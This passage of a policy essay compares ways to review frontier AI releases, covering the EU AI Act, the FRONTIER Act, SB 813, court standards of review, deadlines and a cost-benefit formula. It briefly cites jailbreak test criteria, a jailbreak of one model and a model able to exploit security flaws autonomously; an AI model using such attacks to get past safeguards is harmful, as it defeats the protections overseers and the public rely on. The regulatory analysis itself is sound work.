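Officials in Europe can take a model off the market. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose such a risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

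Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Under the safety and security chapter, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This requirement is the clearest legal counterpart to Georgia's required finding, but the company both writes and applies the test of acceptability. The test must use measurable levels of risk and leave a margin for error.

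The company must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the time of launch. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already fully assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception may cover many routine upgrades.

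The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then ask a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

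No company needs the Commission's permission to launch, so its review comes after release, as does most of METR's work at Anthropic. Unlike METR, the Commission can compel a company to hand over evidence and to change its decision. The Commission has held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use them.

### Testers without powers

The two best-known government testing bodies have much less authority. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a launch. It tests models with their developers' consent, and can act on its findings mainly by sharing them with the company and, where permitted, the public.

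Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), also tests models by agreement. The Commerce Secretary, not the centre, issued the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way puts the centre's budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically.

In November the centre's independence also came into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House had already put pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which the centre tested. The request may have been meant only to coordinate the several agencies that take part in reviewing models. But unlike Georgia's appeal judges, who did not report to the prosecutor, testers who answer to the White House will find it harder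 to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

### Licensed verifiers

Some legislators want private organisations to review AI systems under public supervision. California took a small step in that direction on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, the same day OpenAI announced its support. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating, and procedures for suspending, "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

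No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states this expressly, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. A developer might still want an audit for protection in court, because the law makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system.

A federal bill would make verification compulsory for the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June and introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Like SB 53, it would make large developers publish and obey a safety framework, but it would add minimum requirements for frameworks, set by the Commerce Department,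 and a yearly independent audit of compliance. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted material at any time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the verifier's job as judging whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

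The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that phrase with a balancing test. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite answers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the approach because it avoids fixing technical standards in law, where they would soon be out of date. Verifiers would have to propose their own methods and measures when they applied for a licence, and these could supply some of the missing precision.

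The bill initially uses the same measure of computing power as California's law to define which models it covers, and officials may raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because they must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing power and so might require a lower threshold. California's law at least requires a yearly recommendation on whether to update its definition in either direction.

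### Who must prove what

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

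Anthropic would have learned much more from such an order than from the letter it received in June, but the bill might not have prevented that letter. The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary who preferred export law could cite the same ground.

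Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates found it weaker than the bill already before Congress.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He proposes mandatory vetting by either the Commerce Department's testing centre or licensed verifiers, and would keep failed models off the market. Any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible as far as possible. He would raise the centre's budget to at least $100 million a year.

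| Rule or proposal | Status | Who reviews | What it takes to stop a model | Developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's Attorney General | No such power; a court can impose a fine if the state proves a violation | State courts |
| EU AI Act | In force | AI Office | Commission must justify the measure | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed verifier, then Commerce Secretary | Secretary must show imminent catastrophic risk | Agency hearing, then federal courts |
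| Anthropic's draft | Draft | Evaluators without licences | Government must convince a court of imminent catastrophic risk | A court decides from the start |
| Third Way's proposal | Proposal | Government centre or licensed verifiers | Model fails the review | Not specified |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. The company could release it under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, since nobody could prove an imminent catastrophe. Mandatory vetting would presumably make the company wait until the reviewers were satisfied. Georgia required proof from the side that wanted the irreversible step. The developer is that side when a model's weights will be published, so Third Way's proposal is closest to Georgia's design.

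The drawback of that choice is delay. Sexton acknowledges that companies release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If the burden is on the developer, a slow reviewer could block useful models by failing to finish its review.

In his November essay, Amodei listed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The last two concern how fast companies build models, and a review confined to releases could not enforce them. A developer could obey every rule about release while using its strongest model, not yet released, to help build a stronger one.

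### Speech, delegation and fair procedure

A law that required a licence before release would face constitutional challenges in the United States, including on free speech grounds. Courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from speaking until an official approves. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeal panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's export licensing of it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never decided it. A developer that publishes weights could make a similar argument.

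The government would answer that weights mostly function as a machine does and express little that a human reader could understand. A hosted service looks even less like a publication. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The question remains open, and the answer could differ between published weights and a hosted service.

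If release counts as speech, the Constitution would require safeguards close to the two in *Gregg*. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about march permits, the U.S. Supreme Court required officials who license speech to follow "narrow, objective, and definite standards". In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required the censor to bear the burden of proof and a court to decide promptly. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* well. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof where *Freedman* requires it but leaves the developer to start the challenge. The benefit-against-risk test would probably be too loose for *Shuttlesworth* if officials used it to grant licences, but the bill uses it only to guide and license verifiers.

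Disclosure laws raise a smaller free-speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions about catastrophic risk. California would reply that courts allow the state to require factual information about a product. A requirement to disclose test results is easier to defend this way than a requirement to disclose a company's view of what risk is acceptable.

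Administrative law limits how far officials can stretch old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Both cases make export rules a weak legal basis for a general AI licensing system, though Congress could still create one through a clearly written statute.

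Private verifiers raise another difficulty, because Congress may not hand government power to private parties. In 2025 the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy that a private company helps to run, partly because the responsible agency kept the final say. That reasoning favours the FRONTIER Act's design, in which the verifier refers a danger and the Secretary decides. Third Way's second option would be more open to legal challenge if a verifier's refusal kept a model off the market with no official involved.

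Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but there is an exception for emergencies. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to shut dangerous surface mines at once because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern, and waives advance notice only if the danger is too close to allow it. The Act's weak point is its vague definitions. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A developer would struggle to tell in advance how foreseeable a danger must be before officials can act on it.

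### Who controls the reviewers

A law can also fail because the industry it regulates gains too much influence over it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory rules only for the few laboratories with the most capable systems. This would spare small companies, but the few companies with the most at stake would know the rules best and argue about them most.

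Verifiers are vulnerable to pressure from their clients, who pay them. Sexton warns that badly designed verifiers could become "rubber stamps for industry". SB 813 bans any payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the client. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and would have Congress's auditors report on the market every year.

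Its strongest protection is the threat of revoking a verifier's licence. Officials would have to do this if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, praises both this threat and competition among verifiers, but the two may work against each other. Verifiers competing for the same few clients can try to attract them by being lenient, and they are penalised only once somebody notices that a safeguard was inadequate. That could happen quickly for ordinary faults, but a verifier that was careless about the risk of a rare catastrophe might keep its licence for years and lose it only after the disaster.

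An agency could shorten that delay by rechecking a random sample of each verifier's work, or by assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose. Either would need experts independent of the industry, who are scarce. Singer and colleagues disclose that, since they finished work on *Trust but Verify*, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another member now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

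## How strictly to review, when, and with what power to stop a release

Even an expert, independent reviewer can make no difference if it must accept the developer's findings, or if it reports after thousands of people have downloaded the model. The rules for review must also set how far the reviewer defers to the developer, which decisions it examines, when it acts and what it can order.

### Four degrees of deference

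In court, the standard of review sets how much the reviewing judges defer to the original decision. A guide by the Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, defines the main standards and cites several cases in which the standard determined the outcome.

Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh ("de novo"), as if nobody had answered them before. They reverse a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. They review matters of judgment, such as whether to exclude a witness's testimony, for abuse of discretion, and uphold any choice within a broad range.

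Clear-error review can decide a case by itself. In *Amadeo v. Zant* (1988), a Georgia prisoner sentenced to death claimed that officials had concealed a memorandum that would have helped him challenge how they chose jurors. A federal trial judge believed him, but an appeals court reached the opposite conclusion from the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court found significant evidence on both sides, so it restored the trial judge's finding.

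Courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Lawyers call the more thorough form of this test a "hard look", and the best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, most of which owners could permanently detach. The safety agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, so it dropped the rule.

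The Justices asked whether the agency had examined the relevant evidence and connected it rationally to its choice. They did not decide whether the rule was worth $1 billion. One way an agency can fail this test is if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". If detachable belts were the trouble, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not considered doing so, and all nine Justices agreed that it failed the test for this reason.

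Five of them also faulted the agency's reasoning about the belts. Pierce (2026) recalls that Justice Rehnquist disagreed for the other four, arguing that a change of administration is a legitimate reason to weigh costs and benefits differently. Hard-look review allows such changes of priority, at least if the decision-maker admits to them. A new chief executive willing to take more risk could say so and still pass the review.

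An example shows how much depends on the standard of review. Suppose a developer has adopted the hacking criterion sketched earlier, which forbids a public launch if any single technique for getting past the safeguards works on more than five of 100 test tasks. The best technique clearly works on five. During a sixth task the target computer crashes, and the log fits either a successful attack or an unrelated fault. The developer records a fault, finds that the model passed, and decides to launch it publicly. Nobody reruns the sixth task, which would take an hour, and the written finding does not explain why. The reviewer thinks the attack probably worked.

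| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Did the technique work on more than five tasks? | Probably, so the launch stops |
| Clear error | Could a sensible person read the log as the developer did? | Yes, so the launch goes ahead |
| Abuse of discretion | Was a launch to everyone, rather than a preview, a reasonable choice for a model that passed? | Yes, so the launch goes ahead |
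| Hard look | Did the developer explain why it discounted the crash and did not rerun the task? | No, so the decision goes back |

Hard look review works best here because an hour's work may well settle the question. But a developer can often pass it by writing a fuller explanation instead of making a better decision, and the Ninth Circuit's guide describes the courts' version as "highly deferential".

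The reviewer also needs a rule about mistakes that make no difference. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a ruling that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had acted arbitrarily when it refused to authorise some e-cigarettes. The FDA had failed to consider the manufacturers' marketing plans. SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* reports that the lower court used the wrong test to decide whether that failure was harmless. If a developer skips a test that could have changed its finding, the reviewer should send the decision back. If the test could not have changed the finding, the reviewer can note the lapse and let the release proceed.

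### Choosing a standard for each part of the decision

A reviewer can apply different standards to different parts of a decision. When a dispute mixes law and fact, American courts split it where they can and choose a standard for each part based on the kind of work it involves. The appeals court decides a question afresh if answering it means developing a principle that later cases will use, but usually defers to whoever heard the evidence if it means weighing details particular to the case.

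Release decisions split in a similar way. Suppose a tester had to correct one line of the model's code before an attack succeeded. Whether the attack "worked" is a question about what the criterion means, and it will come up again. The reviewer should decide it afresh and publish the answer, to give the vague wording a settled meaning. Why a particular computer crashed is a question of fact, and the people who ran the test may know things that aren't in the log.

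However, a reviewer has less reason to defer to a developer's factual findings than an appeals court has to defer to a trial judge's. Both the developer and the judge saw the evidence firsthand, but only the developer has a stake in the result, since it will earn money if the model passes. Its findings are more like those that one party drafts and the judge signs. The Ninth Circuit still reviews such findings for clear error, but with "particularly close scrutiny".

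No reviewer that exists today could repeat every test. A reviewer could instead rerun the few tests whose results came closest to the pass mark, where a small bias would change the outcome, and accept the other results unless the reruns turned up problems.

### Which mistakes deserve an appeal

Georgia required an automatic appeal for every death sentence but not for life sentences. The appeal protected people from undeserved execution but did not correct undeserved leniency, which Stewart and colleagues thought the Constitution allowed.

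Copying Georgia's system directly would mean reviewing every decision to release a model and no decision to refuse release. That makes sense for developers, which earn money by launching and so have more reason to launch too early than too late. Officials have more reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them if a model they let through causes a disaster, but few people will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. To guard against the mistake each decision-maker has most reason to make, review should cover both releases by companies and restrictions by governments.

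American courts generally apply the same scrutiny whether an agency adopts a rule or removes one. In *State Farm*, where an agency had removed a safety rule, the Justices held that the direction of the change "does not alter the standard of judicial review". But they required a fuller explanation from an agency that reverses itself than from one that never acted. By the same reasoning, officials who withdraw a model already in use should have to explain more than officials who ask for a delay before launch, because customers already depend on the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the June order against Anthropic's models, issued after their launch, for creating "uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere".

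The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction of a model, open or closed, to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever legal authority officials rely on. A court seems better suited than Congress to review a restriction, because Congress could take months and might split along party lines over a company the president disliked.

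A court reviewing the June order would start with whether the government had the legal power to issue it. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must decide for themselves whether a statute authorised an agency's action before asking whether the action was arbitrary. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that the Commerce Department would have struggled to show that it had this authority. The department's theory seems to depend on foreigners' potential access to outputs that do not exist yet, but its own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. Officials might instead have added the models to the list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. Anthropic could therefore have won without any ruling on whether Fable was dangerous.

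### Who could bring the appeal

A developer may not want to challenge a government restriction, even though it is the obvious party to do so. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who asked it to. Its customers may have had less to lose from a dispute.

Tobacco law offers a precedent for letting customers sue. A federal statute lets anyone "adversely affected" challenge the FDA's refusal to allow a tobacco product onto the market. In *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the FDA argued that only the manufacturer that had applied could sue, but seven Supreme Court Justices held that retailers could too. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA* (2025) quotes Justice Barrett's reason, which is that retailers also "lose the opportunity to profit". A business that sells a service built on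 an AI model is in much the same position. The ruling interprets only the tobacco statute, though, so Congress would have to write similar words into a law on AI.

An appeal against a release is harder to start than an appeal against a death sentence. The people whom a dangerous model will harm do not yet know it, and someone who fears a future cyberattack would struggle to show that a particular launch had injured them. If review depended on a complaint, it might begin only after the damage. Georgia made its appeal automatic even though every condemned prisoner had a strong reason to ask for one, and the case for automatic review is stronger for releases because nobody can be expected to ask.

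A company's decision to withhold a model usually needs no appeal, because withholding a good model loses the company revenue and so gives it a reason to reconsider. The exception is a model that some people can use and others cannot. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access under the government's approved list in August, and found no published criteria for joining it. A hospital has a reasonable complaint if it cannot use a model to check its software for flaws while a rival hospital can. A written reason and a second opinion from someone who did not compile the list would resolve most such complaints cheaply, without a court.

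Reviewing only approved releases also has a drawback, because safety officers can refuse more often to avoid the embarrassment of being overturned. Developers could limit this effect by recording the reasons for each refusal, even if reviewers examine them only after a complaint.

### Before the launch or after it

A developer can have a model reviewed before release or after it. For published weights, only a review before release is much use. A later review may still prevent most of the harm if the developer hosts the model and can change or withdraw it.

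But withdrawing a model also hurts users who did nothing wrong. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now build on frontier models, and such customers had no warning of the June shutdown.

Holding a model back takes time that developers may not have. A draft of the June executive order would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the final version allows 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* welcomed the change because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. Anthropic's three releases of Fable averaged about eleven weeks apart, so a 90-day review of each would usually still have been running when the next was ready.

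Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support government approval of releases but worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. They look to the FDA, which follows a drug through several stages of research before deciding whether to approve it. A reviewer that had followed a model since its first dangerous-capability tests would need less time at the end and would be less likely to discover a serious problem only the day before launch. But a reviewer who has advised on a model for six months may find it hard to reject.

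The timing of review should therefore depend on the kind of release. Weights should be released only after a full review. A hosted model with new dangerous abilities should get a short review before release, perhaps while selected partners use a preview. A minor update to a model that has already passed can be released at once if the reviewer can examine it afterwards and order changes.

### What the reviewer can order

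Georgia's statute allowed its highest court only to affirm a death sentence or send the case back. At least once, the court went further and itself reduced a death sentence for rape to life imprisonment.

A release reviewer needs more options than approving or blocking a launch. It should approve a sound decision and send back one with a gap in the evidence. If it finds a specific weakness, it can attach a condition, such as requiring the developer to start with a limited preview or block a certain kind of request. It should refuse a release, or order a recall, only when no condition would make the model safe enough. A reviewer that can only block a launch may hesitate to act on anything short of a catastrophe, so adding milder powers could make it stricter.

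Sending a decision back achieves little unless the reviewer also says what happens in the meantime. The insurers who brought *State Farm* won in June 1983, and the agency had to reconsider, amend or keep the rule. But drivers still went without the devices the rule required, because the original deadline for large cars had passed and the agency had already reported that manufacturers could not comply before September 1985. In 1980 the agency had estimated that the devices would save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them.

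When a reviewer sends an unreleased model back to its developer, the model should stay unreleased until the developer responds. If the model is already in use, the reviewer must decide whether to leave it available, restrict it or switch it off in the meantime. The reviewer should explain that decision too, because it may matter more to users than the final one.

### A deadline and what follows it

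Officials can also stop a release by never finishing their review. De Mooy proposed safeguards against this in August, when the White House was about to complete its framework in private. She suggested judging any such framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
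- Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

She wants developers to be able to predict before they finish training whether a model will need review. She accepts computing power as a rough screen but not as a definition of danger, because cheap further training can change what a model can do. She also asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and for prompt notice of any restriction. If officials stopped reporting, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated lapses could end the programme unless legislators renewed it.

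Her answers to the second and fourth questions amount to a review procedure with a maximum length and five possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to explain each outcome in writing by reference to published standards. The developer would receive the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions for security. It would also be told how to get any restriction lifted, and could appeal to a different authority.

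A closed list prevents the informal pressure that OpenAI experienced. Under De Mooy's rules, officials could have asked for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but they would have had to record the request as a decision with reasons, and OpenAI could have appealed. However, one loose item can weaken the list. Officials could renew a "bounded delay" repeatedly unless the rules also limited the number of renewals.

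The most contentious part of her plan is that the developer may release the model if the deadline passes without a decision. This default stops officials from blocking a release by failing to act, and it makes them spend their time on the models that worry them most. It also requires the government to justify a restriction, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

But the hardest cases take longest, so the models most likely to reach the deadline undecided are the ones experts have the most doubts about. An understaffed reviewer would approve models by running out of time. A developer could exploit the deadline by handing over its evidence late, or by handing over more than anyone could read in 30 days. Congress could weaken the whole system by cutting the reviewer's budget, without repealing anything.

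Tobacco law uses the opposite default. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless selling it would be appropriate for the protection of public health. An undecided application does not get the product onto the market. Delaying a flavoured e-cigarette does society little harm, but delaying an AI model that helps defenders find flaws in hospital software could do a great deal.

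De Mooy's default seems right for a hosted model, provided that the review period starts only when the developer has supplied a complete file and that the reviewer can still order changes after launch. For published weights, the default should be to wait, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, is permanent. A developer that suspects officials of stalling the review of its weights should be able to ask a court to set them a deadline.

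### When a review is worth its cost

A rough calculation shows what a review has to achieve. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose developers consider 100 models for release, of which 10 have a serious fault. They catch six of the faulty ones and approve the other 94, so the share of approved releases that are faulty, *q*, is 4/94. A reviewer then examines all 94. Let *s* be its chance of catching a fault that the developer missed, and *f* the rate at which it wrongly stops a sound release. *H* is the harm avoided by stopping a faulty release, *D* the cost of stopping a sound one, and *c* the cost of a single review. Review pays when

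q·s·H > (1 − q)·f·D + c

The left side is the expected benefit per review, and the right side is the expected cost. If the reviewer catches half of the missed faults (*s* = 0.5), it stops two faulty models. If it wrongly stops 5% of sound ones (*f* = 0.05), it also stops 4.5 of the 90, on average. If we ignore the cost of the reviews themselves, the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost only when *H* is more than about 2.25 times *D*.

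A reviewer that relies on the developer's own evidence tends to miss what the developer missed. If *s* falls to 0.25, the reviewer catches only one faulty model and still stops 4.5 sound ones, so *H* must exceed about 4.5 *D*. Independent access to the model is therefore worth paying for, within limits. When *s* is 0.5, each dollar added to the cost of a review raises the required *H* by $47, because 94 reviews catch only two faulty models.

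*H* is easy to exaggerate. If a fault has a one-in-100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, stopping it avoids an expected harm *H* of $10 million. At the first threshold, review is then worthwhile only if wrongly stopping a sound model costs less than about $4.4 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $7.7 million, more than that limit, if a two-week delay cost it 1% of its revenue for those two weeks. If the chance of disaster were one in ten, *H* would be $100 million and review would easily be worthwhile.

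Stricter review raises both *s* and *f*. Suppose that the figures above describe a strict reviewer, who decides afresh, and that a deferential reviewer, who looks only for clear errors, catches 10% of missed faults and wrongly stops 0.5% of sound models. The deferential reviewer does more good than harm once *H* exceeds about 1.1 *D*, but prevents much less harm than the strict one. Once *H* exceeds about 2.5 *D*, the strict reviewer does more good overall, despite wrongly stopping more sound models. On these numbers, deferential review suits releases with modest stakes, and strict review suits those that could go badly wrong.

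The formula treats every stop as complete, although a condition on release might remove most of the harm with a fraction of the loss. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, though the developer and its customers bear the losses from delay, while strangers may suffer the harm. An average can hide a small chance of a disaster too large to measure in money. The formula also takes *q* as fixed, but developers might test more carefully if they expect a review, which would lower *q*, or less carefully if they count on the reviewer to find their mistakes. Finally, it leaves out sound models that developers wrongly withheld, since those never reach the reviewer.

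Nobody knows the values of *q*, *s* or *f* for AI releases. Planting known faults in some of the reviewer's files would give an estimate of *s*. Estimating *f* is harder, because if a model is never released, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless. But a second team could re-examine a sample of the stopped releases without knowing the first team's verdict.

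## Comparing a release with earlier and rival releases

Even a strict review of one release can miss the arbitrariness that troubled Justices Stewart and White in *Furman*, because it shows only across several decisions. Georgia therefore required its highest court to check whether each death sentence was out of line with the penalty in similar cases. *Pulley* later made that comparison optional for the states, and by the time of *Walker* the Georgia court was barely making it. Reviewers who want to compare AI releases this way must first decide which ones count as similar.

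### How the comparison group settles the answer

Suppose a jury sentences a man named Doe to death for killing a shopkeeper during a robbery. Doe has an earlier conviction for violence. Juries in the same state have already sentenced 20 other robbery murderers, five of them to death. The appeal court could compare Doe with any of these groups (all the figures are invented):

| Comparison group | Cases | Death sentences | Share |
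|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery murderers sentenced to death | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All robbery murderers | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Those who killed one person | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Those who killed one person, where the prosecutor sought death | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Those who killed one person and had an earlier conviction for violence | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The court could accurately call Doe's sentence either typical or a penalty that only one such killer in eight receives, depending on which row it used. The top row is useless because it would show 100% whatever Doe had done. The row about prosecutors is more misleading because it leaves out 11 killers for whom they did not seek death, which would hide any arbitrary choices they made. The last row matches Doe best, but it has only three cases, so one different verdict would have moved the share to 33% or 100%.

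A court has less room to pick a convenient comparison group if it chooses the group before looking at the sentences imposed and matches cases only on facts that the written criteria already treat as relevant.

Any new AI release looks normal when it is compared only with other released models. A useful comparison group also includes models that developers delayed, withheld or offered only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

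### Few releases, and some without precedent

Frontier releases are few, and the one that most needs a comparison may have no precedent. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for hacking, so OpenAI had no earlier decision about a model at that level to compare. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Mythos models are probably the nearest cases, but Anthropic has no matching level because its policy never had a formal threshold for hacking. GovAI noticed that the policy's February rewrite removed even the references to hacking.

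A reviewer can learn more from a few releases by comparing individual findings instead of whole decisions. For example, OpenAI was uncertain about both GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability and its autonomy, but responded to the two uncertainties in opposite ways. Both findings concern the same model, so differences between models cannot explain the contrast. OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as stronger signs of one ability than of the other, but a reviewer who compares the findings will know to ask what it was.

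Comparing companies also requires a shared measure. One outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could give every model the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts.

### What a public register would record

Releases would be much easier to compare if somebody kept a public register that recorded every decision to release or withhold a model in the same format. The right-hand column below is an entry for Fable 5, filled in from public information.

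| Field | What it would contain | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Framework version and the wording applied | Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy was in force at launch; no threshold for hacking |
| Capabilities found | Result on a shared test, or a range if the score is sensitive | Same underlying model as Mythos 5; no shared score |
| Safeguards required | What the criterion demanded and what the developer installed | Strong safeguards installed; no written requirement cited |
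| Conditions | Who may use the model, and how | General access |
| Outcome | Release, preview, delay, refusal or withdrawal, with dates | Released 9 June, off from 12 June, back on 1 July |
| Later incidents | Jailbreaks, misuse and break-ins, added as they emerge | Amazon's jailbreak, followed by a new classifier |

The gaps that matter for comparison are in the first three rows. Without a criterion or a shared score, a reader cannot tell whether another model was a similar case.

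The register should record the framework version because developers change their wording. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares old and new versions. One threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, and now covers only a model that "has been used" that way. A model that could be used that way but hasn't been could have met the old threshold, but would not meet the new one. Another framework's heading for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That change may matter less than it seems, since the company was also supposed to reduce the risk with mitigations under the old version.

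The field for later incidents would let people test the criteria, though only with evidence from models that were released. If models that barely passed caused incidents more often than other released models, the pass mark was probably too low.

Developers would object that an entry for a withheld model reveals an unannounced product, and that detailed test results help attackers. The register could delay publishing entries for withheld models by, say, six months, and keep sensitive results in a sealed section that only reviewers see. California already receives confidential summaries of some risk assessments, which is a partial precedent for the sealed section.

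### Fixed baselines and moving ones

Companies already compare their models with others, but mostly to decide how much protection a model needs. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe several baselines for measuring the risk a model adds: what people could do unaided, what was possible at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a rival's model. They think such comparisons are generally sensible, partly because the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they are concerned about using rivals as the baseline.

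A baseline set by rivals moves whenever one of them releases something, but a baseline tied to a date stays fixed. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model replaces specialists whom a team would need if the best AI models were still those of 2023. OpenAI defines one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement relative to what its researchers could do in 2024.

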